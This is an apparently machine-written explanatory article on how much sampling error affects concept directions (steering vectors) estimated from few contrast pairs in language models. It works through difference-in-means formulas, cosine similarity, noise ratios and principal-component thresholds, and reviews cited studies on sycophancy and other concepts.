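# How uncertain are concept directions estimated from few contrast pairs?

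## How a concept direction is computed from contrast pairs

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Researchers often find that a concept such as honesty, refusal or sadness corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of these numbers, with texts that express the concept lying further along it than texts that do not. To estimate this direction, they collect pairs of matching texts, one with the concept and one without, record the model's internal numbers for both, and average the differences. They use the direction to monitor models, change their behaviour and study how concepts relate to one another. Like any average over a sample, the estimate has some error, which tends to be larger when there are fewer pairs.

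Suppose a researcher wants to find a direction for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. The researcher has ten multiple-choice questions in which a user describes their background, states an opinion and asks the model to choose between answers A and B, one of which agrees with the user. The researcher runs each question through the model twice, once with the agreeing letter filled in and once with the other, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then subtracts one run's activations from the other's for each question and averages the ten differences into a single vector. From this, the researcher claims that the model has a sycophancy direction at this layer and that texts scoring high on it are sycophantic.

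The ten pairs are an illustration, but the rest of the set-up comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), who used 1,000 pairs for sycophancy in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) makes a claim similar to the one in the example, about the stage of training at which models become sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues relied mainly on behavioural benchmarks. To corroborate the results, they computed a sycophancy direction in each of three model families, from 450 question pairs, and scored the training datasets by how far they project onto it. The top-scoring datasets all came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example responses. The reliability of that ranking depends on how accurately the direction was estimated.

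### From texts to a vector

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. Panickssery's team studied Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Each of these activations is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

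A contrast pair consists of two texts that differ mainly in whether they express the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives an example about short-sightedness, in which a question offers a choice between ten dollars now and a hundred dollars after a week. One text ends with the answer letter for the ten dollars, the other with the letter for the hundred. The texts are identical up to that letter, so whatever the question contributes equally to both activations cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

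Write a(x) for the activation of text x at the chosen layer and token, and xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ for the positive and negative texts of pair i. With n pairs, the recipe is:

dᵢ = a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)

v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Each dᵢ is a pair difference, and their mean, v, is the concept direction. The order of adding and subtracting doesn't matter, so v also equals the mean of all positive activations minus the mean of all negative ones, and is usually called the difference in means. Re-pairing the same texts therefore leaves v unchanged, but it changes how widely the pair differences scatter. Braun points out that it also changes how closely they agree in direction. Any estimate of error is computed from the scatter.

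Panickssery and colleagues called their version contrastive activation addition, or CAA. They read the activation at the answer letter, compared all layers, and found that effects in the 7-billion-parameter model were strongest around layer 13. They then added the vector to the model's activations while it generated text, which is the "addition" in the name. A vector used this way is called a steering vector. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies difference in means to a neural network for particle physics, describes it as the most common way to build steering vectors in language models.

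One main alternative is to train a linear classifier to tell positive from negative activations and use its weights as the direction. The other is to use the first principal component of the pair differences, which is the axis along which they vary most.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared all of these and gave a reason to prefer the mean. Let D be the pair difference of a randomly drawn pair and μ its true mean. For any candidate vector v, the expected squared distance splits into two parts:

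E‖D − v‖² = E‖D − μ‖² + ‖μ − v‖²

Only the last term depends on v, and it vanishes when v equals μ. The true mean is therefore the best single shift for moving negative activations as close as possible to their positive partners. The principal component can differ greatly from this mean, because the axis of greatest variation need not be the axis of the average shift. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, there would be no variation and the component would be undefined. In Im and Li's test on corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, steering with the mean gave 90% of answers matching the behaviour, against 82% for the classifier and 68% for the principal component. However, the theorem is about μ, which a researcher with ten pairs can only estimate by averaging their differences.

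### Cosine similarity

Researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, to measure how closely their directions agree. It equals the dot product of the vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. It depends only on the vectors' directions, so doubling a vector does not change it.

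In a model whose activations have only three numbers, two contrast pairs might have the differences (3, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 2). Their mean is v = (2, 1, 2). The dot product of v with the second pair difference is 2·1 + 1·2 + 2·2 = 8. Both vectors have length 3, since the squares of their entries sum to 9. Their cosine similarity is therefore 8/(3·3), or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. The vector (1, 2, −2) would be perpendicular to v, because their dot product is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0.

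In the same example, each pair difference has a high cosine with the mean (0.92 and 0.89), but the two have a cosine of only 0.65 with each other. The cosines with the mean are higher because the mean includes each difference. Ten pair differences of equal length that were all perpendicular to one another would each still have a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with their mean. Unrelated noise vectors in thousands of dimensions would give a similar value, since random directions there are almost perpendicular. A cosine of 0.32 in the ten-pair sycophancy study could therefore occur even if the pair differences had nothing in common.

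### Detecting, steering and comparing

A direction can be used to detect its concept in new text. The researcher measures the dot product or cosine of the text's activations with the direction. Panickssery and colleagues coloured the tokens of model responses by this measure. With the refusal vector, phrases like "I cannot help" scored positive and a phrase about hacking a friend's account scored negative. Yang and colleagues' scoring of training data is also detection, on a much larger scale.

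Steering multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the model's activations, which shifts the output towards the concept, or away from it if the multiplier is negative. The results vary a lot between concepts. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. Adding the corrigibility vector raised it from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, both operations lowered the probability, from 0.63 to 0.60 with addition and to 0.56 with subtraction. The sycophancy vector had a more visible effect on open-ended questions, where the smaller Llama 2 Chat model praised a user's idea of eating only dessert when the vector was added and objected when it was subtracted.

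A direction that detects a concept well may not steer the model well. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction separated positive from negative examples well but pushed the output the wrong way.

The remaining use of concept directions is to compare concepts. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed separate directions for sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim) and genuine agreement (repeating a true one). In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the cosine similarity between the two fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the team concluded that the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares the directions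 for 171 emotions, which gives 14,535 cosine similarities per model. Comparison is the use most affected by a poor estimate, because the angle itself is the finding and noise in either vector changes it. A detector only needs to rank texts in roughly the right order.

### Three questions about one vector

The announcement in the ten-pair study conflates three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether there is any signal, meaning a consistent difference between the positive and negative activations. The second is how close the estimate is to the direction that unlimited examples of the same kind would give. The third is whether that limiting direction represents the intended concept.

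A concept direction can sort unseen examples well even when it is imprecisely estimated. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 1,036 concepts from synthetic stories, pairing each concept with an opposite, such as honesty with deception. With only eight stories on each side, the median probability that an unseen story with the concept scored higher than one with its opposite was 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But two directions for the same concept, computed from separate sets of eight stories per side, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, which is an angle of 62 to 67 degrees.

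An estimate can be close to its limit even if the limit is not the right concept. In CAA, Panickssery and colleagues observed that activations always separate by answer letter, whatever the behaviour. If a coin flip decides whether A or B is the sycophantic answer, ten pairs will split seven to three or more unevenly 34% of the time. At seven to three, v contains 0.4 times the difference between the activations for A and B, which has nothing to do with sycophancy. With 1,000 pairs, v typically contains about 0.03 times that difference. But if the sycophantic answer is always A, v contains the whole difference, however many pairs are used.

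Subtler versions of the second case are common. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which is about steering a model between particular words, notes that positive and negative texts often differ in more than the concept, for example in length, syntax, answer format and task framing. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) suggests that CAA's sycophancy vector may mix sycophancy with the content of the forced answer, because CAA forces two different answers while leaving the user's stated belief in place. Its alternative keeps the answer the same and removes the belief from one of the two texts.

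Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested how a sycophancy direction affects justified agreement. The direction was the mean activation before disagreeing answers minus the mean before agreeing ones, in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Adding it cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had sided with both of two contradictory opinions, and by 14% on true statements, such as that the Earth is round. So the direction carried some general push towards disagreement. The larger drop on the contradictory opinions shows that its effect was not purely general, although Buchan's geometric analysis found that the direction projects equally onto both kinds of agreement.

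Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) perhaps separate sampling error from the choice of contrast most cleanly, in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They computed directions for 36 behaviours with seven prompt formats, which differed in whether the text included the answer letter, an instruction or worked examples. Within one format, directions computed from 200 to 500 examples agreed at above 0.99, so almost no sampling error remained. Between formats, directions computed from the same examples agreed at between 0.07 and 0.86. As examples are added, the directions therefore approach a different limit in each format, and at most one of these limits can be exactly the behaviour's direction. Format matters less when it doesn't change the contrast. Scherbakov and colleagues wrapped the same stories in five different prompts, averaged only over the story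 tokens, and got mean cosines of about 0.92 to 0.97.

### How many pairs researchers use

Published concept directions have been computed from as few as one pair and as many as several thousand. Activation Addition, the forerunner of CAA, used a single pair of prompts, for example "Love" minus "Hate". Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 pairs for each of their seven behaviours. They said they used more than one pair to reduce noise. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 sentence pairs for each personality trait, matched for length, topic and syntax. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 pairs per concept, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad".

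Studies of sycophancy alone cover most of the range in the number of contrast pairs used. Buchan computed a direction from a subset of 50 short prompts on 25 topics. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used about 2,000 pairs, and *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, an early experiment on Llama 2 7B, averaged over 5,000. Studies that have a language model write their examples can also afford large sets. Scherbakov and colleagues generated 1,000 stories for each side of each concept, at roughly 48 cents per concept.

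These counts are not fully comparable, because the examples differ in variety and the studies judge "enough" by different measures. A hundred sentences from one template vary far less than a hundred stories in several languages and genres, so their average settles after fewer examples, but it settles on the direction for that template. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) measured the effect of steering and found that it began to converge beyond about 100 examples, while a single-pair vector transferred poorly to the test questions. However, the model's behaviour can stabilise before the vector does. For the vectors themselves, Braun and colleagues reported that with 5 to 30 examples the scatter within one prompt format was wide enough to hide the differences between formats.

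## The mathematics of sampling error in a concept direction

The number of pairs a researcher needs depends mainly on how widely the pair differences scatter compared with the length of their average. A simple model makes this exact. Suppose that each pair difference is a true mean plus noise:

dᵢ = μ + εᵢ

Here μ is the average that unlimited pairs of the same kind would give, and εᵢ is whatever is peculiar to pair i, such as its topic or wording. The noise averages to zero and is independent from pair to pair. Its covariance matrix is Σ, whose diagonal holds the variance of each of the d entries. The sum of that diagonal, tr(Σ), is the total variance, which is also the average squared length of the noise. The noise ratio compares it with the squared length of the true mean:

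τ² = tr(Σ) / ‖μ‖²

If τ² is 10, the noise in a single pair difference is typically √10, or about 3.2, times as long as the signal.

### From the noise ratio to an angle

The estimate from n pairs is v = μ + ε̄, where ε̄ is the average of the n noise vectors. The noise vectors are independent, so their variances add, and dividing their sum by n divides its variance by n². The expected squared length of ε̄ is therefore n·tr(Σ)/n² = tr(Σ)/n, which equals ‖μ‖²·τ²/n.

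The cosine between v and μ is v·μ divided by the two lengths. Its ingredients are:

v·μ = ‖μ‖² + ε̄·μ

‖v‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2ε̄·μ + ‖ε̄‖²

High dimension simplifies both lines. Noise that spreads over thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed vector, so ε̄·μ is close to zero. The squared length ‖ε̄‖² stays close to its average, because it is a sum of thousands of small contributions. The true mean and the noise then form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, with v as the long side, and

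cos(v, μ) ≈ 1/√(1 + τ²/n)

The tangent of the error angle is τ/√n. Once the angle is small, halving it takes about four times as many pairs.

Now suppose that a second researcher computes v′ from n fresh pairs. The dot product of the two estimates is

v·v′ = ‖μ‖² + μ·ε̄ + μ·ε̄′ + ε̄·ε̄′

The last three terms are close to zero, since each noise vector is almost perpendicular to the signal and to the other noise vector. Both lengths still include their noise, so

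cos(v, v′) ≈ 1/(1 + τ²/n)

This is the square of the previous cosine. Two estimates agree less with each other than either does with the truth, because both are noisy. With τ² = 10, the formulas give:

| Pairs | Cosine with the true direction | Angle from the true direction | Cosine between two independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 72° | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 55° | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 35° | 0.67 |
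| 100 | 0.95 | 18° | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 6° | 0.99 |

The sycophancy direction estimated from ten pairs would be 45 degrees from the true direction. In general, an estimate needs about 9τ² pairs to reach a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction, and about 49τ² pairs to reach 0.99.

A noise ratio of 10 is realistic for at least one large set of concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues found an agreement of 0.39 to 0.47 with eight stories per side, which corresponds to a τ² of about 9 to 13.

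Split-half agreement understates the accuracy of the direction estimated from the full dataset, but the formulas can correct for this. If the directions from two halves of a dataset have a cosine of r, directions from two full-sized datasets would have a cosine of about 2r/(1 + r). The cosine between the full-dataset direction and the true direction is about the square root of that. In the ten-pair study, the expected cosine is 0.33 between directions from two halves of five pairs, 0.50 between directions from two full sets of ten, and 0.71 between the ten-pair direction and the true direction.

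A direction can be highly statistically significant and still inaccurate. Cosines between unrelated vectors in 4,096 equally noisy dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. If two estimates have a cosine of 0.33, their agreement is about 21 standard deviations above zero, and chance is very unlikely to explain it. Yet each estimate is still 55 degrees from the true direction. Two estimates that agree at only two standard deviations above chance are each about 80 degrees off.

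### When the approximation fails

The derivation assumes that the noise spreads over many dimensions, but d may greatly overstate their number. The effective dimension, tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²), is a better measure. It equals d when the noise is equal in every direction and falls towards 1 as the noise concentrates on a single axis. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026), which analyses the hidden states of language models during reasoning, notes that the effective dimension of these states is often much smaller than their raw width.

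With τ² = 10 and five pairs, the agreement between two estimates varies by about 0.01 around 0.33 if there are 4,096 equally noisy dimensions. If the same amount of noise is confined to ten dimensions perpendicular to μ, the agreement varies by about 0.2. In the ten-dimension case, the formula gives only a rough average, and the result of a single split-half comparison could be far too high or far too low.

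Noise along μ causes the opposite problem, because it raises τ² but only noise perpendicular to μ changes the estimate's direction. If some pairs express the concept twice as strongly as others but all point the same way, τ² is above zero although every estimate has exactly the right direction. When noise is equal in all dimensions, the distinction hardly matters, because a single axis holds only 1/d of the variance. It matters more when pairs vary mainly in strength.

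The pairs may also not be independent. Suppose a researcher writes 100 pairs from ten templates, ten pairs each, and half of the noise variance comes from the template. The variance of the mean is then tr(Σ)·(0.5/10 + 0.5/100), or 0.055·tr(Σ), the same as for about 18 independent pairs. Randomly splitting the pairs into halves would not reveal this, because both halves would contain the same templates.

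### Estimating the noise ratio

A researcher has to estimate the noise ratio τ² from the same few pairs, and the obvious method, dividing an estimate of tr(Σ) by ‖v‖², gives a value that is much too low. The squared length ‖v‖² averages ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/n, so it includes noise as well as signal. With τ² = 10 and five pairs, it is on average about three times ‖μ‖². Even with a correct estimate of tr(Σ), the researcher would get a noise ratio of about 3.3 and expect a cosine of 0.77 with the true direction instead of 0.58. If the pairs contained only noise, the method would still predict a cosine of about 0.71.

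Dot products between distinct pairs avoid the bias. The noise in pair i is independent of the noise in pair j, so the expected value of dᵢ·dⱼ is exactly ‖μ‖². The dot product of a pair difference with itself has the expected value ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ). This gives a simple recipe:

M = the average of dᵢ·dⱼ over all i ≠ j

Q = the average of ‖dᵢ‖² over all i

estimated τ² = (Q − M)/M

M also equals (n‖v‖² − Q)/(n − 1), which avoids computing every dot product. For the pair differences (3, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 2) from the earlier example, M is 3 + 0 + 4 = 7 and Q is (13 + 9)/2 = 11, so the estimated τ² is 4/7, or about 0.57. The squared length of their mean is 9, which exceeds M by 4/2 = 2, in agreement with the bias formula.

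M is an unbiased estimate of ‖μ‖², and Q − M is an unbiased estimate of tr(Σ). The ratio (Q − M)/M is not exactly unbiased, and it is unstable when M is close to zero. M can even be negative. When it is, the pairs are compatible with no signal and put no upper limit on τ².

High dimension also makes M more precise. With τ² = 10 and 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, the standard error of M from five pairs is about 7% of ‖μ‖². Five pairs can therefore be enough to estimate the direction's error well, even when that error is large. With an effective dimension of 50, the standard error would be about 45% or more.

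*Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* (2026), a paper on contrastive learning, derives the same correction for vectors of length 1. If the true mean of such vectors has length A, the squared length of an average of n of them is too large by (1 − A²)/n on average. As in the earlier example, a vector's dot product with an average that includes it is also too high, and the paper derives the same expected excess. This excess inflates Braun's measure of agreement, the mean cosine between the pair differences and their steering vector, so a researcher with few pairs should compare each pair difference with a steering vector computed from the other pairs.

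### Variance as the number of examples grows

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) analyses sampling error in a closely related method. Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) in 2018, and researchers have mostly used them with image classifiers. To find a direction for stripes, for example, they train a linear classifier to distinguish striped images from random ones. Using a different set of random images gives a different vector.

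The main theorem covers CAVs from logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The concept examples stay fixed while the number of random examples, N, grows. Writing β_N for the vector from N random examples and β_∞ for its limit, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that √N(β_N − β_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance matrix. They make four assumptions:

- The random examples surround the average concept example, so that a non-negligible share of them lies beyond it in every direction.
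- The classifier's intercept, α_N, falls as the random examples come to outnumber the concept examples, at a rate that makes N·exp(α_N) settle to a constant.
- The vector β_N converges to a fixed limit.
- The random activations have light tails, as bounded or normally distributed activations do.

The third assumption is that the vector converges. The theorem adds the rate of convergence and the distribution of the remaining error. Under a further technical condition, the total variance falls as 1/N.

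The result for the difference in means is simpler and requires much weaker assumptions. If the random examples are independent and their activations have finite covariance Σ_z, the total variance is exactly tr(Σ_z)/N for every N, by the same calculation as for ε̄ above. This variance alone does not give an angle, because the angle also depends on the length of the true mean.

Holding the concept examples fixed also leaves out part of the error. If they are a sample of size n, their noise adds tr(Σ_x)/n to the variance, where Σ_x is their covariance. Adding random examples doesn't reduce this term. Wenkmann and Garreau note that concepts in Broden, a widely used set of annotated images, have about 50 examples on average. With 50 concept examples, and if concept and random examples are equally noisy, going from 50 random examples to 5,000 only about halves the variance. In an appendix, Wenkmann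 and Garreau varied the number of concept examples instead and found that larger concept sets also made the vectors more stable.

Their main experiments covered four types of data:

- images, with concepts such as "striped" in ResNet-50 and other image classifiers
- tables, with the concepts "male" and "female" in a small network that predicts income from census data
- text, with positive, negative and neutral adjectives in a BERT sentiment classifier and in SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters
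- images with text, in the vision-language models CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

For each N between 10 and 300, Wenkmann and Garreau computed 50 vectors from different random samples, measured their total variance, and repeated the procedure ten times. They report that variance fell approximately as 1/N throughout. The fitted curves suggest that 1/N describes the difference in means well and the classifiers less closely. In one layer of the BERT model, the fit for the difference in means was 2.42/N plus a constant of practically zero. For logistic regression in the same layer, it was 4.02/N + 0.121, so the constant made up about 90% of the variance at N = 300. For a stable direction, they recommend the difference in means with as many examples as possible.

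Researchers often use a CAV to compute a TCAV score, which is the share of a class's inputs, such as photographs of zebras, for which a small step along the CAV would raise the model's score for that class. In most settings, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew, even though the CAV became more precise. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline inputs, for which the step has almost no effect. The TCAV score counts only the sign of each effect, and when the true effect is zero, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative however precise the CAV becomes.

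*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) models this with a normal distribution and also covers effects slightly above zero. If the true effect is 1% of the noise from a single example, the estimated sign is right 54% of the time with 100 examples and 84% with 10,000. More data helps in such cases, but far too slowly to be useful.

The two papers disagree about how to reduce the variance of the score. Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting the random examples into several sets and averaging the scores from each, and they found that the variance fell in proportion to the number of sets. Schnoor and colleagues object that each vector is then estimated from fewer examples, which makes it noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. They compute one vector from all the examples and replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one, so that an effect near zero counts as about half a vote.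 In their model, this can give the same average score as splitting, with no more variance. Both papers favour using all the examples together when the goal is the direction itself.

### The threshold for principal components

The mean improves gradually with every added pair. The first principal component, the main alternative that doesn't use a classifier, may carry no information about the concept direction until the number of pairs passes a threshold.

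The standard result concerns data with equal noise in every dimension and some extra variance along one hidden direction. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, describes the signal as lying on a line while the noise fills the whole space. Let β be the extra variance divided by the noise variance in any one dimension. As Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018) explain in *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, the first principal component of n samples in d dimensions correlates with the hidden direction only if

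β > √(d/n)

Below this threshold, the correlation concentrates around zero as n and d grow together. This is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who found it in 2005. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 samples, the threshold is 6.4.

For contrast pairs, the result depends on whether the researcher first subtracts the mean, as principal component analysis normally requires. Subtracting it removes μ, so the component can align with the concept only through variation in the concept's strength. Suppose that τ² is 10 and that this strength has a standard deviation across pairs of 10% of its mean. Then β is 0.01 × 4,096/10, or about 4.1, which is below the threshold for 100 pairs. The component would be nearly perpendicular to the concept, while the mean of the same 100 pairs would have a cosine of 0.95 with it. The component would need more than about 244 pairs to start aligning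 with the concept.

Without the subtraction, the component does much better. The pair differences then form a data matrix consisting of one repeated signal plus noise, and Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, prove that matrices of this kind have a similar transition. In terms of the noise ratio, β is d/τ², so the condition becomes

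n > τ⁴/d

With τ² = 10 and d = 4,096, a single pair satisfies it. Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, derives the accuracy above the threshold, which for pair differences becomes

cos² ≈ (1 − τ⁴/(nd)) / (1 + τ²/n)

The denominator is the same as for the mean, and the numerator accounts for the accuracy lost by ignoring which way each difference points. With five pairs and τ² = 10, this loss is negligible, and both methods give a cosine of 0.58 with the true direction. With 20 pairs and τ² = 300, the component is below its threshold and carries no information about the true direction, whereas the mean still has a cosine of 0.25 with it.

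According to *The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models* (2025), no method can recover many kinds of hidden direction below the BBP threshold when the sign and strength of the signal in each sample are unknown. This limit does not apply to contrast pairs, because the researcher knows which text is positive and the mean uses that knowledge.

Principal components are even riskier when noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Casaburi and Vivo (2026), in *Eigenvalue Crossings and Discontinuous BBP Transitions in Spiked Euclidean Random Matrices*, analyse a different kind of matrix that has such noise. The first component can follow the noise while a lower one already contains the signal. As the signal grows, the two can swap order, and the first component's overlap with the signal jumps from zero to a substantial value. If pair differences behave similarly, a small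 change in the dataset could completely change the estimated direction.

### A test with a known direction

Nobody knows μ in a real language model, so researchers cannot directly check the cosine between an estimated direction and μ. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, built artificial activations with a known target direction. Each activation was the sum of the target direction and 20 to 120 background directions, with random strengths. The positive and negative examples differed only in the average strength of the target. For each setting, they drew 400 contrast pairs, computed the difference in means and measured its cosine with the target. They did this 6,000 times, with between 512 and 5,120 dimensions.

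They compared the cosine with a signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the squared length of the estimated mean difference divided by tr(Σ⁺) + tr(Σ⁻), where Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariances of the positive and negative activations. For unmatched examples, this ratio is roughly 1/τ², plus a bias of 1/n from using the estimated mean difference. For matched pairs, it understates 1/τ² because its denominator includes variance from shared content, which cancels in the subtraction.

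The rank correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and the cosine was 0.91 across runs. Within groups of runs that shared dimensions and background, the median correlation was 0.92. The ratio had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the maximum overlap between the directions, and a modest one (−0.33) with the number of active background directions.

The mathematics predicts a high correlation because, with n fixed at 400, the cosine depends only on τ², and the signal-to-noise ratio estimates 1/τ². The experiment therefore supports the first cosine formula under noise that is not perfectly uniform, but it does not test how accuracy changes with the number of pairs. It also covers much noisier data than the examples above. If the backgrounds of the two texts in a pair are independent, the formula predicts cosines from about 0.85 in the easiest settings, where the noise ratio is over a hundred,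 to about 0.08 in the hardest, where it is in the tens of thousands.

Bhattarai and Alhanai then tested six real models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each of 38 multiple-choice datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, they computed a steering vector from half of the data and tested it on the other half. They measured steerability as the increase in the model's preference for the target answer per unit of steering strength. Across datasets and layers, the correlation between steerability and the signal-to-noise ratio was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Pooled across models, the correlation was 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer, although the rank correlation fell to 0.56 when they controlled for the dataset.

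The correlation between signal-to-noise ratio and steerability could be an artefact of vector length, because the ratio's numerator is the steering vector's squared length, and a longer vector shifts activations more at the same steering strength. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the numerator separately on the personality datasets. In the Qwen and Gemma models, its correlations with steerability were 0.60 to 0.72, so length may explain much of the result there. In the two Llama models, they were only −0.03 and 0.12, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for the full ratio, so length alone cannot explain the result.

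Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that the ratio predicts steerability because it tracks how well the vector recovers the true direction. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and the formulas give another reason to doubt this explanation. The seven safety datasets contain 11,435 questions, so half a dataset has about 800 on average. With 800 pairs, the cosine with the limiting direction would be above 0.99 if τ² were 10, and would fall below 0.9 only if τ² exceeded about 190. Unless real pair differences are that noisy, sampling error is too small to explain why some of these vectors steer better than others. More likely, a low noise ratio indicates that a concept shifts the activations in much the same way from one text to the next, so a single vector suits most texts.

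## How much measured directions change when the examples change

According to the formulas for sampling error, two estimates of a direction from separate samples should agree more closely as the samples grow, at a rate that depends only on the noise ratio. Several studies have recomputed directions from different examples, and their results fit the formulas well when the new examples are of the same kind as the old ones. The directions can change far more when the examples come from a different writer, prompt or dataset.

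### Matched and unmatched stories

Scherbakov and colleagues ran the largest test, using their synthetic stories for 1,036 concepts. Two language models wrote the stories in five languages and ten genres. The stories in a pair start from the same setup, protagonist and constraints, but one expresses the concept and the other its opposite. The team computed directions in Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B from separate samples of these stories.

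The median agreement between directions rose from between 0.39 and 0.47 with eight stories on each side to between 0.91 and 0.93 with 128. An agreement of 0.43, the middle of the eight-story range, implies a noise ratio τ² of about 10.6. With 128 stories, that ratio gives an expected agreement of 0.92, in the middle of the measured range, so a single noise ratio fits both results.

For these samples, Scherbakov's team drew the concept stories and the opposite stories independently. In a further test they kept each story with its partner and compared directions from separate sets of 250 and 500 pairs. Solving the formula for τ² gives a consistent value within each kind of sampling:

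| Sampling | Stories per side | Median cosine | Implied τ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 | 0.39–0.47 | 9.0–12.5 |
| Independent | 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 9.6–12.7 |
| Matched pairs | 250 | 0.988–0.990 | 2.5–3.0 |
| Matched pairs | 500 | 0.994–0.995 | 2.5–3.0 |

Matching cuts the noise variance τ² nearly fourfold, from about 10.6 to about 2.8. When the two sides are sampled independently, the concept side may happen to contain more Russian fables and the opposite side more English letters, and subtraction leaves that difference in the direction. Matched partners share such features, so they cancel. If S is the total variance of the activations on each side and C is the part that partners have in common, the noise is 2S for independent samples and 2S − 2C for matched ones. The ratio of 2.8 to 10.6 implies that C is about 74% of S, so about that share of the variation between stories is unrelated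 to the concept and cancels under matching.

Matching helps because it determines which texts enter the sample, which is consistent with Braun's point that re-pairing a fixed set of texts leaves their mean difference unchanged. By the formula, eight matched pairs would give directions that agree at about 0.74 instead of 0.43. To reach a cosine of 0.95 with the limiting direction, a researcher would need about 25 matched pairs, compared with about 95 unmatched stories on each side.

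### Why classification works before the direction settles

At a τ² of 10.6, a direction estimated from eight unmatched stories per side is about 49 degrees from the direction it would approach with unlimited stories. But even with eight stories, the median probability of ranking an unseen concept story above an opposite one was 0.81 to 0.93, and it rose to between 0.985 and 0.997 with 128 stories.

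A detector scores a new story x by its dot product with the estimated direction v = μ + ε̄, so the score is μ·x + ε̄·x. The second term is an error, but much of it is the same for every story because all activations at a layer share a large component. Only the part that varies from story to story can change the ranking, and it is small if the new stories' noise is nearly perpendicular to ε̄, as it tends to be in many dimensions.

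If the noise is normally distributed and equally strong in D dimensions, the probability of ranking the two stories correctly is

Φ(cos(v, μ)·√D/τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a cosine of 0.66, a τ² of 10.6 and 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, the average gap between the two scores would be about 13 standard deviations. The detector would practically never make a mistake, even though its direction was 49 degrees off.

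The real detectors did make mistakes, which suggests that the noise in story activations occupies far fewer dimensions. The eight-story results correspond to a D of about 19 to 54. These values are rough, because they would give a probability of 0.90 to 0.98 with 128 stories, somewhat less than Scherbakov's team measured. The gap may arise because the noisiest dimensions, perhaps those that distinguish languages and genres, contain little of the concept. Additional stories would then remove the most harmful noise from the direction, and classification would improve faster than the cosine alone implies.

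### Concepts that need more examples

The directions for some concepts settle with far fewer pairs than those for others, and the order is similar in every model. Scherbakov and colleagues ranked the concepts by how well directions from separate sets of 250 pairs agreed, and found rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between models. Contrasts between leadership archetypes were all in the fastest third, and those involving honour and shame were all in the slowest third. The slowest 5% in all three models included contrasts that matter to AI safety research: truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, egoism versus altruism, and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralisation.

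Directions settled more slowly when the word frequencies on the two sides were more similar, with rank correlations of about 0.59 to 0.65, and this explains much of the order. This is plausibly because liars and truthful people in these stories use much the same words, so the average difference between their stories is small compared with the scatter. A direction may also settle quickly because the concept stories share a distinctive vocabulary. It then partly represents those words, so quick convergence doesn't show that a direction represents only the concept.

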